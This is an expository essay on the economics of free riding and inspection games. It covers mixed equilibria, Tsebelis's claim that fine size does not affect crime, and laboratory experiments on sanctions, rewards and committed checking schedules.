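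When effort varies smoothly and the members' efforts simply add up, the total doesn't show who made a small reduction, because any member could have caused it. Legros and Matthews showed that the group can still come close to efficiency if one partner occasionally shirks at random. Take two partners, Clara and David, with the same costs of effort as before. The efficient effort is 1 each, which gives a surplus of 1. Suppose Clara works at 1 nine times in ten and otherwise does nothing, while David always works at 1. Output is then either 2 or 1. It can fall below 1 only if David cuts back when Clara does nothing, so the contract can make David pay Clara a heavy fine whenever output is below 1, and he never has to pay it if he works at 1.

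The contract must also leave Clara willing to randomise. It can do this by paying her (*x* − 1)²/2 whenever output *x* is at least 1 and giving David the rest. If David works at 1, Clara's pay exactly covers the cost of whatever effort she chooses, so she is indifferent. If David cuts back, he runs a one-in-ten risk of the fine, and a fine of 1.7 is enough to deter him. The average surplus is 0.95, compared with 0.75 under equal sharing. Clara only breaks even under this rule, but the two can divide the gain however they like through a fixed payment from David.

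If Clara shirks only one time in a hundred, the average surplus rises to 0.995, but the fine must rise to about 24, or twelve times the efficient output. Legros and Matthews found that how close the partners can come to full efficiency depends on how large a fine they can bear.

This answer to Holmstrom is ingenious but fragile. It works only if David believes that Clara shirks at the right rate, but he can't observe her effort and she has no particular reason to keep to that rate. Legros suggested that each partner could receive private instructions from a random device, or that the probabilities could represent the partners' beliefs about each other.

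### Collective penalties in the laboratory

*Collective Incentives and Cooperation in Teams with Imperfect Monitoring* (Mengel, Mohlin and Weidenholzer, 2018) reports an experiment on group penalties at the University of Essex. Participants played in fixed groups of four for 50 periods. In each period, they received 30 tokens, of which they had to keep 10 and could either contribute or keep the other 20. Each contribution paid 10 tokens to every member, so everyone earned 50 if all contributed and 30 if nobody did. Participants learned the exact total and received a report on each of the other members that was correct only 60% of the time.

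In one treatment, members voted before contributing on whether to punish the whole group if anyone withheld. The computer put one randomly chosen vote into effect and told everyone the result. The penalty cost each member 20 tokens, twice the gain from withholding. In another treatment, members made this decision only after they had seen the total. Two further treatments let members pay 5 tokens to take 15 from a particular person, either after seeing the reports or under a plan they had announced beforehand. These were the approximate results in the last ten periods:

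| Treatment | Contribution rate | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 34% | 36.8 |
| Individual punishment, decided afterwards | 29% | 33.5 |
| Individual punishment, committed beforehand | 50% | 35.1 |
| Group penalty, decided afterwards | 30% | 33.7 |
| Group penalty, committed beforehand | 62% | 40.0 |

The group penalty raised contributions only when members could commit to it beforehand, as Holmstrom's argument implies. In the first 25 periods, groups that could commit to the penalty earned about 4 tokens per person less than groups with no punishment. In the last ten periods they earned about 3 tokens more, but this difference was only marginally significant.

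Groups that vote for a penalty may be more cooperative even without one. The computer chose one vote at random to decide the rule, so Mengel and colleagues could compare groups with the same number of votes in favour but different rules. With two votes in favour, 76% of members contributed when the penalty was in force and 43% when it was not. With three, the figures were 92% and 56%. With only one, contributions differed little and members earned about 4 tokens less on average under the penalty, but neither difference was significant. On average, fewer than two of the four members voted for the penalty.

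Choosing the penalty may help a group to cooperate. A selfish member would vote for it only if they expected everyone to contribute, so if the group adopts it, the others have a reason to expect the same. Haig Nalbantian and Andrew Schotter (1997) imposed a similar all-or-nothing contract in an earlier experiment. Mengel and colleagues report that effort in that experiment rose at first but by the end was no higher than without a penalty. The contrast suggests that choosing the penalty matters, but the two experiments differed in other ways, and none of the main treatments at Essex imposed the penalty on groups that had no say in it.

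## Why do free riders and inspectors both randomise when checking is costly?

A group that cannot tell from the total who withheld their contribution can pay an inspector to check. The resulting inspection game has only one equilibrium, in which the inspector checks some of the time and the members free ride some of the time.

### Origins in arms control

Serious work on the problem began in the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of treaty inspections (Avenhaus 2004, *Applications of Inspection Games*). A country that had promised to limit its weapons might cheat, and inspectors could not look everywhere. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher 1962) models an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to spread over a series of events, such as weapons coming off an assembly line or tremors that could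 be underground nuclear tests.

Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, retell Dresher's game as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. Suppose the inspector can check on only one of two nights, and the smuggler can make one trip and sees any inspection that takes place. The smuggler gains 1 from a successful trip, loses 1 if caught, and gets 0 by staying at home. If the inspector always checked on the same night, the smuggler could travel safely on the other. In equilibrium, the inspector checks on the first night with probability 1/3. A smuggler who travels that night succeeds with probability 2/3, for an average payoff of 1/3. A smuggler who waits travels safely on the second night if the inspector has already checked, and otherwise stays at home, which also gives an average of 1/3.

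An inspector who stays away on the first night never learns whether the smuggler travelled. In this game the inspector doesn't need to know, because nothing the inspector does on the second night matters if the smuggler has already made the trip. The inspector can therefore act as though the trip were still to come. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that the inspector also doesn't need this information in a game where the violator may act several times, for different rewards, until an inspection catches them.

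In Dresher's game, one side's gain was the other's loss. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) drops that assumption and describes the game in terms that fit free riding well, with one player who has promised to perform a duty and another who may occasionally check that it was done. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

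Arms-control officials often complained that analysts always assumed a state might break a treaty it had ratified. Avenhaus replied that analysts can show a state has reason to comply only by working out what it would get by cheating.

### Four outcomes and no resting place

The simplest inspection game has one member, one inspector and one round. The member gains *g* by withholding and pays a fine *F* if a check reveals it. The inspector pays *k* for each check, rather than having a fixed stock of inspections, and earns a reward *r* for each detection. In the four-member token game, a member gains *g* = 12 by withholding all 20 tokens. The example also sets *F* = 30, *k* = 3 and *r* = 15. The table gives payoffs relative to what each side gets when the member contributes and the inspector doesn't check.

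| | Inspector checks | Inspector doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Member contributes | Member 0; inspector −*k* = −3 | Member 0; inspector 0 |
| Member withholds | Member *g* − *F* = −18; inspector *r* − *k* = 12 | Member *g* = 12; inspector 0 |

The potential free rider and the inspector choose at the same time. The inspector decides before learning the group's total, because otherwise the inspector would know from a total of 80 that nobody had free ridden.

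None of the four outcomes is stable. If the member contributes and the inspector doesn't check, the member could gain 12 by withholding. The inspector would then do better to check and earn 12. Facing a check, the member would rather contribute than lose 18, and the inspector would then stop checking to save the 3 tokens.

### The two rates

Let *q* be the probability of a check and *p* the probability that the member withholds. Contributing gives the member 0, and withholding gives *g* − *qF* on average. The member is indifferent when these are equal, which requires

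*q* = *g*/*F* = 12/30 = 40%.

Not checking gives the inspector 0, and checking gives *pr* − *k* on average. The inspector is indifferent when

*p* = *k*/*r* = 3/15 = 20%.

No other pair of rates is stable. If the inspector checked only 30% of the time, the member would gain an average of 3 tokens by withholding and would always withhold, so the inspector would do better to check every time. If the inspector checked half the time, the member would lose an average of 3 tokens by withholding and would always contribute, so the inspector would have no reason to check.

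As with the hider and guesser in the marble game, each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs. If the gain from withholding doubles to 24, the checking rate doubles to 80%, but members still free ride 20% of the time. If the inspector's reward doubles to 30, free riding halves to 10% and the checking rate stays at 40%. The fine does not appear in the formula for free riding, so a heavier fine reduces only the checking rate.

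The gain from withholding in the token game is 12 whatever the others do, so the same rates apply to each of the four members separately. All four contribute in about 41% of rounds. A given member withholds and is fined 8% of the time, and withholds and escapes 12% of the time. Each member ends with an average of 27.2 tokens, compared with 32 if all contributed and 20 if nobody did. Half of the 4.8-token shortfall comes from withheld contributions and half from fines. The inspector's rewards exactly cover the cost of the checks. The fines bring in twice as much as the rewards cost, so they can fund the scheme. The scheme assumes that members can pay the 30-token fine, but about one free rider in ten would have less than that at the end of the round, before any fine, because too few of the others had contributed.

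Both sides randomise only if the fine *F* exceeds the gain *g* from withholding and the reward *r* exceeds the cost *k* of a check. If the fine were only 10, a member would gain 2 by withholding even if a check were certain. Everyone would withhold, the inspector would check every time, and the fine would amount to a fee. If the reward were only 2, the inspector would lose 1 on every successful check, so nobody would check and everyone would again withhold. Free riding is therefore certain if *F* is below *g* or *r* is below *k*. But no fine or reward, however large, makes full contribution an equilibrium if checks are costly and the inspector earns only by catching people.

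### Ticket inspectors and drug testers

In July 1997 the Munich newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported the city treasurer's complaint that ticket inspectors on the city's public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus analysed the case as an inspection game. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare but pays a fine if checked, and the transport association keeps the fine. In equilibrium, the share of passengers checked is the fare divided by the fine, and the share travelling without a ticket is the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a 2-euro fare, a 1-euro cost per check and a 40-euro fine, inspectors would check 5% of passengers, and 2.5% of passengers would travel without a ticket.

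Avenhaus found that the checking rate in Munich was close to the prediction, but revenue did not match the equilibrium, in which fines exactly cover the cost of the inspectors. One explanation he offers is that the checks were not really random. Regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors and got away before being checked, and inspectors took too little account of how often, when and for how long different passengers travelled. Honesty could also reduce revenue, because passengers who would buy a ticket anyway leave fewer people to fine, but Avenhaus deliberately left moral motives out of the model. The treasurer's figure alone is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations, which have opposite implications for how much fare dodging there was.

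An inspector may check for reasons other than money. Kirstein (2009), in *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Monitoring*, considers an official who tests an athlete because doping harms the sport and a positive test undoes the harm. If tests are accurate but costly, the official tests at a rate equal to the athlete's benefit from doping divided by the sanction. The athlete dopes at a rate equal to the cost of a test divided by the harm a positive test undoes. When officials care more about the harm, athletes therefore dope less often, although officials test no more often.

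### Checks that make mistakes

The models so far assume that every check reveals the truth. *Inspection games in arms control* describes how errors became important when inspectors began to verify nuclear material by accountancy, which required adding statistical decision theory to the models. A discrepancy in a measured quantity may result from theft or just poor measurement.

Suppose that a check catches a free rider with probability *d* and wrongly accuses a contributor with probability *a*. If the inspector checks at rate *q*, a free rider expects to pay *qdF* in fines and a contributor *qaF*. Only the difference discourages free riding, so the member is indifferent when *q*(*d* − *a*)*F* = *g*, or

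*q* = *g*/((*d* − *a*)*F*).

If checks catch 80% of free riders (*d*) and wrongly accuse 10% of contributors (*a*), the checking rate rises from 40% to 12/(0.7 × 30), or about 57%. Missing one more free rider in a hundred raises the rate as much as accusing one more contributor in a hundred, because each narrows the gap between *d* and *a* by one percentage point. If the gap falls below 0.4, a fine of 30 cannot deter free riding even if the inspector checks every member.

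The free-riding rate depends on what the inspector earns. If the reward is paid only for true detections, a check brings in *pdr* on average, and the inspector is indifferent when

*p* = *k*/(*dr*) = 3/(0.8 × 15) = 25%.

False alarms do not affect this rate, but they do lead to fines for members who contributed. In every hundred checks, the three quarters of members who contribute receive 7.5 accusations and the free riders receive 20, so more than a quarter of the people accused are innocent. A contributor loses an average of 1.7 tokens a round to mistaken fines. Together with the extra free riding, these fines lower each member's average payoff from 27.2 to 24.3.

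The equilibrium checking rate also depends on whether a detected free rider keeps the gain. In the game above, the free rider keeps it and pays the fine. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, assume that a detected violator loses the illegal profit as well as paying the fine. If there are no false alarms and checks catch 80% of free riders, confiscating the 12 tokens would lower the equilibrium checking rate from 50% to about 36%.

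A reward for true detections alone is hard to arrange, because whoever pays it must know which accusations are true. If the inspector instead earns 15 for every accusation, right or wrong, checking becomes more profitable, and the free-riding rate that keeps the inspector indifferent falls to about 14%. If checks wrongly accused more than one in five contributors, the inspector would profit from checking even when everybody contributed. All members could then contribute in equilibrium, but at least a fifth of them would be fined each round despite contributing. An inspector paid this way also has a reason to make checks less careful, and if the false-alarm rate rises far enough, members do better by free riding.

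Inspectors may instead suffer from making false accusations, through appeals or a loss of reputation. Full compliance is then impossible even if checks are free, as Avenhaus shows for a state and a treaty inspector. A free inspection that catches enough violations can deter the state completely if there are no false alarms. Complete deterrence fails when false alarms occur and hurt both sides, because if the state were certain to comply, any alarm would be false and the inspector would prefer not to inspect.

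Kirstein reaches a similar result for drug tests that cost nothing but make both kinds of error. The official decides whom to punish after seeing the test, and wants to punish dopers but not clean athletes. If the official were sure that every athlete was clean, a positive test could only be a mistake, and the official would ignore it. Athletes who knew this would dope. Kirstein finds three equilibria, which he calls lenient, draconian and tyrannic. Suppose the gain, the sanction and the error rates are those of the example above, and the official dislikes a wrongful punishment as much as he values a correct one:

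| Equilibrium | Positive tests punished | Negative tests punished | Athletes who dope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 57% | 0% | 11% |
| Draconian | 100% | 43% | 82% |
| Tyrannic | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When 82% of athletes dope, an athlete who tests negative is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so punishing athletes who pass can make sense. Doping is more common when treatment is harsher because an athlete who expects punishment after either result has little to gain from staying clean. The model does not determine which equilibrium a sport will end up in. It also assumes that officials can disregard a test result, which many anti-doping rules give them little freedom to do.

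### What is random in a mixed equilibrium?

An indifferent inspector still has no obvious reason to check exactly 40% of the time. Taken literally, the equilibrium means that the inspector draws lots with a 40% chance of a check. Organisations do sometimes work this way, as when governments choose at random which tax returns to audit. In their textbook chapter *Mixed, Correlated, and Evolutionary Equilibrium* (1994), Osborne and Rubinstein disagree about whether the equilibrium explains such audits. Rubinstein argues that it does not, because tax authorities audit at random to deter evasion, so they want taxpayers to know the audit rate and are not indifferent about whether to audit. He would model the authority as choosing a rate first and the taxpayer as responding to it. Osborne answers that a model with simultaneous choices works equally well, since the equilibrium audit rate is the same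 in both. His answer is a good defence of the 40% checking rate, but it does not extend to the 20% rate of free riding, because free riding can be much lower when the inspector announces a rate and is bound by it.

Osborne also points out that in some games a player has a separate reason to randomise: it secures the highest payoff the player can guarantee. This is true of the smuggling game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but not of the costly check. There, a member can guarantee 0 by contributing and an inspector can guarantee 0 by staying at home, and neither can expect more than 0 in equilibrium. Kirstein recounts that Manfred Holler therefore proposed that players in an inspection game would choose the safe action. Donald Wittman objected that this is not an equilibrium. If the inspector stays at home, a member who realises it can take the 12 tokens.

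In 1973 John Harsanyi offered a way round the difficulty, with an account in which nobody randomises. Each player's payoffs vary a little from one occasion to the next, and only that player knows how. Suppose a member's gain from withholding is equally likely to be any value from 11 to 13 tokens, and the inspector's cost of checking any value from 2.5 to 3.5. In equilibrium, members withhold when their gain is above about 12.6, which happens 19.5% of the time, and the inspector checks when the cost is below about 2.92, which happens 42% of the time. Both have a definite reason for what they do, but neither can predict what the other will do. As the variations shrink, the two rates approach 20% and 40%. Harsanyi proved that nearly all mixed equilibria can arise in this way.

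The probabilities may also describe what the players believe. The inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that a member has withheld, and the member thinks there is a 40% chance of a check, but each makes a single, perhaps deliberate, choice. In their lecture notes *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) object that the equilibrium then predicts very little. Any choice by either side is consistent with it, and the actual frequency of free riding need not be 20%.

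Finally, the rates can be shares of a population, in which one member in five always withholds and the other four always contribute. Osborne (2004), in another chapter called *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, treats this as equivalent to every member choosing at random. Kolokoltsov and his co-authors explain how a population might arrive at such shares without anybody calculating them. People copy those who have done better. If more than 20% of members free ride, inspectors find that checking is worthwhile and check more. Once the rate of checking exceeds 40%, contributors do better than free riders and others begin to copy them. Free riding then falls below 20%, checking stops being worthwhile, and the process reverses. This argument doesn't guarantee that the swings die out, so a real population might circle around the equilibrium for a long time.

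These readings predict the same frequencies in a single round, but they have different implications for an inspector who keeps records. If each member withholds at random one time in five, a past offence doesn't help predict the next round, and the inspector gains nothing by singling out past offenders. If a fixed fifth of the members always withhold, one accurate check permanently identifies a free rider, and the inspector can stop paying to check everybody else. The members then have a reason to change their habits, and the shares no longer stay fixed. The population reading therefore suits strangers on a train better than four people who meet every week.

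## Do higher fines reduce free riding?

In the equilibrium of the inspection game, the rate of free riding is *k*/*r*, which does not depend on the fine. Most people would expect a heavier fine to deter free riders, but that assumes the chance of a check stays the same when the fine goes up.

### Becker's case for high fines

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats breaking a rule as an ordinary economic choice. People offend if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources elsewhere. A higher chance of conviction or a heavier punishment makes offending less attractive, so either should reduce the number of offences.

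In the token game, a fine of 30 tokens with checks 40% of the time just cancels the gain of 12 tokens from withholding. If the fine rises to 60 and the rate of checks stays the same, the average penalty for free riding is 24 tokens, and any member who cares only about average payoffs will contribute. With the fine at 60, the authority could instead check 20% of the time, which would keep the average penalty at 12 and halve the cost of checking.

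Becker took this saving much further. A fine only moves money from one person to another, whereas police and courts use up resources. If offenders are indifferent to risk, society therefore loses least when the chance of conviction is close to zero and the fine is very large. In the token game, this would mean checking 1% of the time and fining each free rider 1,200 tokens, but no player has that many.

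Becker did not recommend going that far. People with judicial experience commonly believed that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In Becker's theory, this implies that offenders like risk, because people who like risk would rather face a small chance of a heavy punishment than a large chance of a light one. The best policy for such offenders is a more moderate mixture of certainty and severity. Becker also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe.

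### Why the fine drops out

Becker's authority can choose a chance of detection and keep to it. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, instead modelled the police as players who respond to offenders. In the equilibrium of this game, a heavier penalty reduces enforcement and leaves the crime rate unchanged. The example gives these results when the inspector's reward is 15 tokens and a check costs 3:

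| Fine | Chance of a check | Members who withhold | Members caught | Cost of checks per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40% | 20% | 8% | 1.2 tokens |
| 60 | 20% | 20% | 4% | 0.6 tokens |

If the inspector kept checking 40% of the time after the fine doubled, every member would contribute. The inspector would then have nobody to catch and would check less often until, at a rate of 20%, members were again indifferent between contributing and withholding. Becker's authority could save on checks instead of deterring more people. In Tsebelis's game, the inspector always saves on checks unless bound to a checking rate in advance.

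In 1989 Tsebelis called it the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" to treat an opponent's choice as a fixed risk, as though one were alone on an island and faced only the weather. Spengler makes the same distinction: Becker's conclusion holds when the probability of detection is set outside the game, but not when it depends on an inspector's payoffs. Tsebelis advised changing the payoffs of the police, since a larger reward for detections does reduce free riding.

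Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, reached this result again in two more complex versions of the game. In the first, the police and the public each lack some information about the other. In the second, they have more than two actions to choose from.

However, it compares only fines that already exceed the gain from withholding. If the fine in the example rose from 10 to 13, free riding would fall from 100% to 20%, and the inspector would check about 92% of the time. Raising the fine further would make checks less frequent without increasing contributions.

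### When the inspector's reward depends on the fine

The free-riding rate is the cost of a check divided by the inspector's gain from a detection. Tsebelis's conclusion therefore holds only if that gain does not depend on the fine. This may be roughly true for a salaried police officer, but it was not true for Munich's transport association, because it kept the fines its ticket inspectors collected.

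If the inspector in the token game keeps the fine instead of receiving a reward of 15, members free ride at the rate *k*/*F*. Doubling the fine then cuts free riding from 10% to 5%. The link can also run the other way. Heavier fines may provoke more appeals, or the inspector may dislike imposing them. The last row of the table supposes that these troubles cost the inspector a tenth of the fine:

| Inspector's gain from a detection | Free riding with a fine of 30 | Free riding with a fine of 60 |
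|---|---|---|
| A fixed reward of 15 | 20% | 20% |
| The fine itself | 10% | 5% |
| 15 minus a tenth of the fine | 25% | 33% |

In all three cases the checking rate falls from 40% to 20%, because the member's payoffs are the same throughout. A heavier fine can therefore reduce free riding, leave it unchanged or increase it, depending on how the group pays its inspector. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015), a theoretical and experimental study, argues that when the law is uncertain, higher fines may make people less willing to punish and so weaken deterrence. This effect and Becker's reluctant juries both belong in the last row.

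Even corruption can make free riding depend on the fine. Suppose a member who is caught can bribe the inspector not to report them, and the two split the gain evenly. A report would cost the member a fine of 30 and earn the inspector 15, so the bribe is 22.5. Raising the fine to 60 raises the bribe to 37.5, and free riding falls from about 13% to 8%. The higher fine reduces free riding here only because the inspector earns more from catching people.

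Soon after Tsebelis's original articles, Weissing and Ostrom (1991) showed in *Crime and Punishment* that changing one player's payoffs alters that player's equilibrium behaviour in some games but not in others, depending on how the players are linked. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) applies this objection to tax evasion, arguing that the payoffs are not independent and that the no-effect result is misleading. These arguments narrow Tsebelis's claim but do not overturn his reasoning. If a fine changes the inspector's payoffs, it affects free riding in equilibrium through the inspector.

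### Theft and inspection in the laboratory

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested whether people behave as the equilibrium predicts. In the experiment, 196 subjects acted either as "inspectees", who could steal from one another, or as inspectors, who could pay to catch them. Heavier punishment reduced inspection, as Tsebelis would expect, but it also reduced theft, as Becker would expect.

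Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, describe the same design in detail. They also had 196 subjects, so the two articles may well analyse the same sessions and should not count as independent confirmations. Subjects at a laboratory in Leipzig first earned money in a quiz, so that thieves would be taking money their victims had worked for. The computer then assigned each subject a role for 30 periods and formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors each period.

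A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector paid 5 points to check one inspectee and received 10 for detecting a theft. The punishment was 6 points in half of the periods and 25 in the other half. In equilibrium, half of the inspectees should steal at either level, while the inspection rate should fall from 83% to 20%. One set of sessions began with the low punishment and the other with the high one. The observed figures below are the ranges for the middle half of the periods:

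| Punishment | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, played first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| High, played second | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| High, played first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| Low, played second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

Theft fell under the heavier punishment, regardless of which punishment level came first. Inspection also fell, but by much less than it would in equilibrium. Rauhut and Junker found that punishment affected theft more than inspection.

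Most inspectees in both groups chose the action with the higher expected payoff, but many did not. With the low punishment, inspectors checked about 55% of the time, so a theft gained 5 points against an expected punishment of 3.3, yet about a third of inspectees did not steal. With the high punishment, inspectors checked 40% of the time, which raised the expected punishment to 10 points, twice the gain, but around two in five inspectees still stole.

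To explain this, Rauhut and Junker simulated players who estimate their opponents' behaviour from their own past encounters. When these players always chose the better-paying action, their rates of theft and inspection rose and fell but averaged out at the equilibrium. The researchers then built two models with randomness. In one, players misjudged how often the other side stole or inspected, and in the other, randomness affected the whole decision. Only the second reproduced the laboratory pattern, when chance and calculation had about equal weight.

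The fit is less impressive than it sounds. Rauhut and Junker chose the amount of randomness after seeing the data, and they acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of randomness they assumed. But the basic idea does not need their particular model. It also follows from quantal response equilibrium, the model of error-prone choice from the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that each extra token of average advantage raises the odds of choosing an action in the token game by 22%. The table compares the resulting rates with those of the exact equilibrium:

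| Fine and reward | Exact: withhold | Exact: check | Noisy: withhold | Noisy: check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine 30, reward 15 | 20% | 40% | 28% | 56% |
| Fine 60, reward 15 | 20% | 20% | 8% | 41% |
| Fine 30, reward 30 | 10% | 40% | 19% | 64% |

When choices are noisy, inspectors respond to a heavier fine by checking less often, but not by enough to cancel its effect. The average penalty for withholding still rises, so more members contribute. Rauhut and Junker give the same explanation in the title of their article, that punishment deters because people are not rational enough to undo its effect.

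The last row resembles a second experiment, Rauhut's (2015) *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, which changed the reward for inspectors instead of the punishment for thieves. In equilibrium, a larger reward reduces theft and leaves inspection unchanged. Among 200 subjects, theft fell, but inspectors also checked more. In both experiments, incentives affected the other side's behavior, as game theory predicts, but they also affected the behavior of the people they applied to, which game theory doesn't predict.

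### Fines and bonuses

A group could try to reward contributors instead of punishing free riders, but the inspection game suggests that this can backfire. Suppose the inspector must pay a bonus of 5 tokens to every member whom a check shows to have contributed, in addition to the cost of 3. Checking an honest member now costs 8, so the inspector will check only if free riders are more common. The free-riding rate that keeps the inspector indifferent is

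(3 + 5)/(15 + 5) = 40%,

twice what it was without the bonus. If an outside fund paid the bonus, free riding would stay at 20%, and the inspector would check about 34% of the time instead of 40%. The bonus makes members more willing to contribute, but once again the inspector's response cancels the benefit.

*Does Punishment Matter?*, a revision of Tsebelis's game that draws mainly on British studies, is less pessimistic about rewards. It finds that incentives for law-abiding people reduce offending more reliably than severe punishment.

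In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2016) compared rewards with sanctions in an experiment at the University of Nottingham. Each of the 178 subjects played as an employer or an employee with the same partner for at least 70 rounds. The employee chose to work or shirk while the employer chose whether to inspect. An employer who caught an employee shirking automatically withheld the 20-point wage. The employer therefore gained exactly what the shirker lost, which is the link between payoffs that Tsebelis's critics described. In the equilibrium of a single round, 75% of employees shirk and 75% of employers inspect.

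In four of the treatments, employers could also spend up to 5 points on either punishing or rewarding the employee, and each point changed the employee's earnings by 3. Some employers could do so only after an inspection, while others could do so whether or not they had inspected. Selfish employers in a single round would never spend these points, so the predicted rates remain 75%. The results were quite different:

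| Employer's extra power | Inspection rate | Shirking rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 46% |
| Punish after an inspection | 56% | 29% |
| Reward after an inspection | 76% | 29% |
| Punish at any time | 55% | 29% |
| Reward at any time | 32% | 15% |

Rewards did not encourage shirking. They were as effective as punishments when employers had to inspect first, and more effective when employers did not have to. Employers who had not inspected rewarded 95% of the employees who worked. Employees received a share of the extra income from better work under rewards, whereas employers kept all of it under punishment. In further treatments where employers could use both, they relied mainly on rewards.

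Punishment seems to have worked mostly as a threat. When employers had to inspect before punishing, employees caught shirking did so again in the next round about half of the time, whether the employer had imposed the maximum punishment or none.

Rewards do better in this experiment than in the calculation above, but they also had two advantages. First, employers could choose whether to pay, so an employee had to earn their goodwill, and the partners stayed together long enough for goodwill to matter. Second, employers learned from their own earnings whether the employee had worked, and needed an inspection only to withhold the wage. An organiser who cannot see who contributed cannot reward the right people without paying for a check.

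### Can a small population remove the paradox?

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) argue in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* that heavy fines do suppress crime once a model accounts for the limited size of real populations. Players in their model imitate more successful peers instead of calculating an equilibrium. In each step, one citizen and one inspector play a round, and each compares their payoff with that of a randomly chosen peer. If the peer did better, the player may copy the peer's choice, with a probability that grows with the difference in payoff.

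In a very large population, this copying makes crime and checking swing around the equilibrium without settling. Over a complete cycle, the crime rate averages exactly *k*/*r*, whatever the punishment. In the token game, an average of 20% of members would free ride whether the fine was 30 or 60. A heavy fine changes the size of the swings. In the example that Ishikawa and Fontanari plot, it pushes crime close to zero at one point in the cycle and close to 100% at another.

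In a small population, chance eventually ends the cycle. If crime disappears during a low point, no criminals are left to copy, so it never comes back. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, starting with half of the citizens committing crimes and half of the inspectors checking. Crime almost always died out when the punishment was very heavy or barely larger than the gain from crime. Crime was most likely to take over when the punishment was moderate.

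A heavy fine works in this model because people copy others faster when they have more to gain by it. With the token-game payoffs and a fine of 30, a punished free rider who meets a successful contributor always switches, while an inspector who could save 3 tokens by not checking switches one time in six. With a fine of 60, the inspector switches only one time in sixteen. Free riders may therefore disappear before inspectors learn that they would earn more by not checking. A fine just above the gain from free riding works differently. All inspectors end up checking, and then free riding slowly disappears.

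The result does not refute Tsebelis, because it depends on pure imitation. If every member contributes and nobody checks, the first member to withhold would gain 12 tokens. The model rules this out only because its members never try anything they have not seen a peer do. A single experimenting member could bring free riding back. The final states that Ishikawa and Fontanari describe are therefore not equilibria of the inspection game. They ask which habit is likely to die out first, whereas Tsebelis asked which rates of crime and checking leave nobody with a reason to change.

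When inspectors are very scarce, the punishment stops mattering and the outcome depends on how much crime there was at the start. With a *k*/*r* of 20%, a population that starts with 10% offenders tends to end with only offenders, because the inspectors quickly give up checking. Oddly, one that starts with 50% offenders tends to end with none. Ishikawa and Fontanari suggest that policy should aim for either very heavy or very light punishments, but a simulation without data or experiments is weak support for that advice.

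### What people infer from a fine

Tsebelis's equilibrium requires potential free riders to expect fewer checks when the fine is higher. *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) measured whether people expect this. Its 675 subjects played once in groups of three. Each group had 1,500 points that would go to the German Red Cross unless one member, the potential offender, took them. Another member chose the chance of detecting a theft, from 25% to 85%, and higher chances cost more. The potential offender saw the size of the sanction but not the chance of detection.

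In some groups the third member chose the sanction, in others the enforcer chose both the sanction and the chance of detection, and in the rest a computer drew the sanction at random. Before deciding whether to take the money, potential offenders stated the chance of detection they expected at each of four possible sanctions. They could earn a bonus for a correct answer.

Enforcers checked more at higher sanctions when a person had chosen the sanction, but not when it was set at random. The first result is the opposite of what Tsebelis predicts. However, the experiment does not directly test the inspection game, because enforcers received no money for catching anyone. A selfish enforcer would have chosen the cheapest option every time, so those who paid for more checking must have cared about the charity or about punishing thieves.

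The potential offenders did not anticipate this pattern. On average, they expected roughly the same chance of detection at every sanction. About 34% expected more detection at higher sanctions, 33% expected less, and the others expected no change or had expectations with no clear pattern. They took the money less often at the higher sanctions than at the lowest one.

People with such beliefs treat the chance of a check as fixed when they respond to a fine, much as Becker assumed. A higher fine can then reduce free riding even if the inspector later checks less often, at least until members notice the change. They may be slow to notice, since Rauhut found that people learn slowly in inspection games. It may take even longer where nobody publishes the rate of checks and members can judge it only from the few they experience.

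## What changes when the inspector commits to a checking schedule?

In the simple inspection game, neither side can bind itself in advance. If the inspector can commit to a checking rate, by making a binding announcement before the others act, free riding can fall from 20% to zero with almost no extra checks. Theorists call this inspector leadership.

Maschler proposed in 1966 that the inspector commit to a checking schedule. He explained that the inspector should lead because the other player has already promised to comply and can't openly threaten to break that promise, while the inspector has made no such promise and is free to publish a plan.

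### The value of a binding announcement

A member of the four-player token game gains 12 tokens by withholding and pays a fine of 30 if a check reveals it. Suppose the inspector announces a checking rate of 41%. A member who withholds expects to pay 12.3 tokens in fines, so contributing is the best reply. At exactly 40% the member would be indifferent. Theorists usually assume that members then contribute, because the inspector could make contributing strictly better by raising the rate slightly.

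The table compares the two arrangements. The last row assumes that the group pays for the inspector and keeps any fines.

| | Both sides choose at once | Binding announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a check | 40% | Just over 40% |
| Members who withhold | 20% | 0% |
| Cost of checks per member | 1.2 tokens | 1.2 tokens |
| Average payoff per member | 28.4 tokens | 30.8 tokens |

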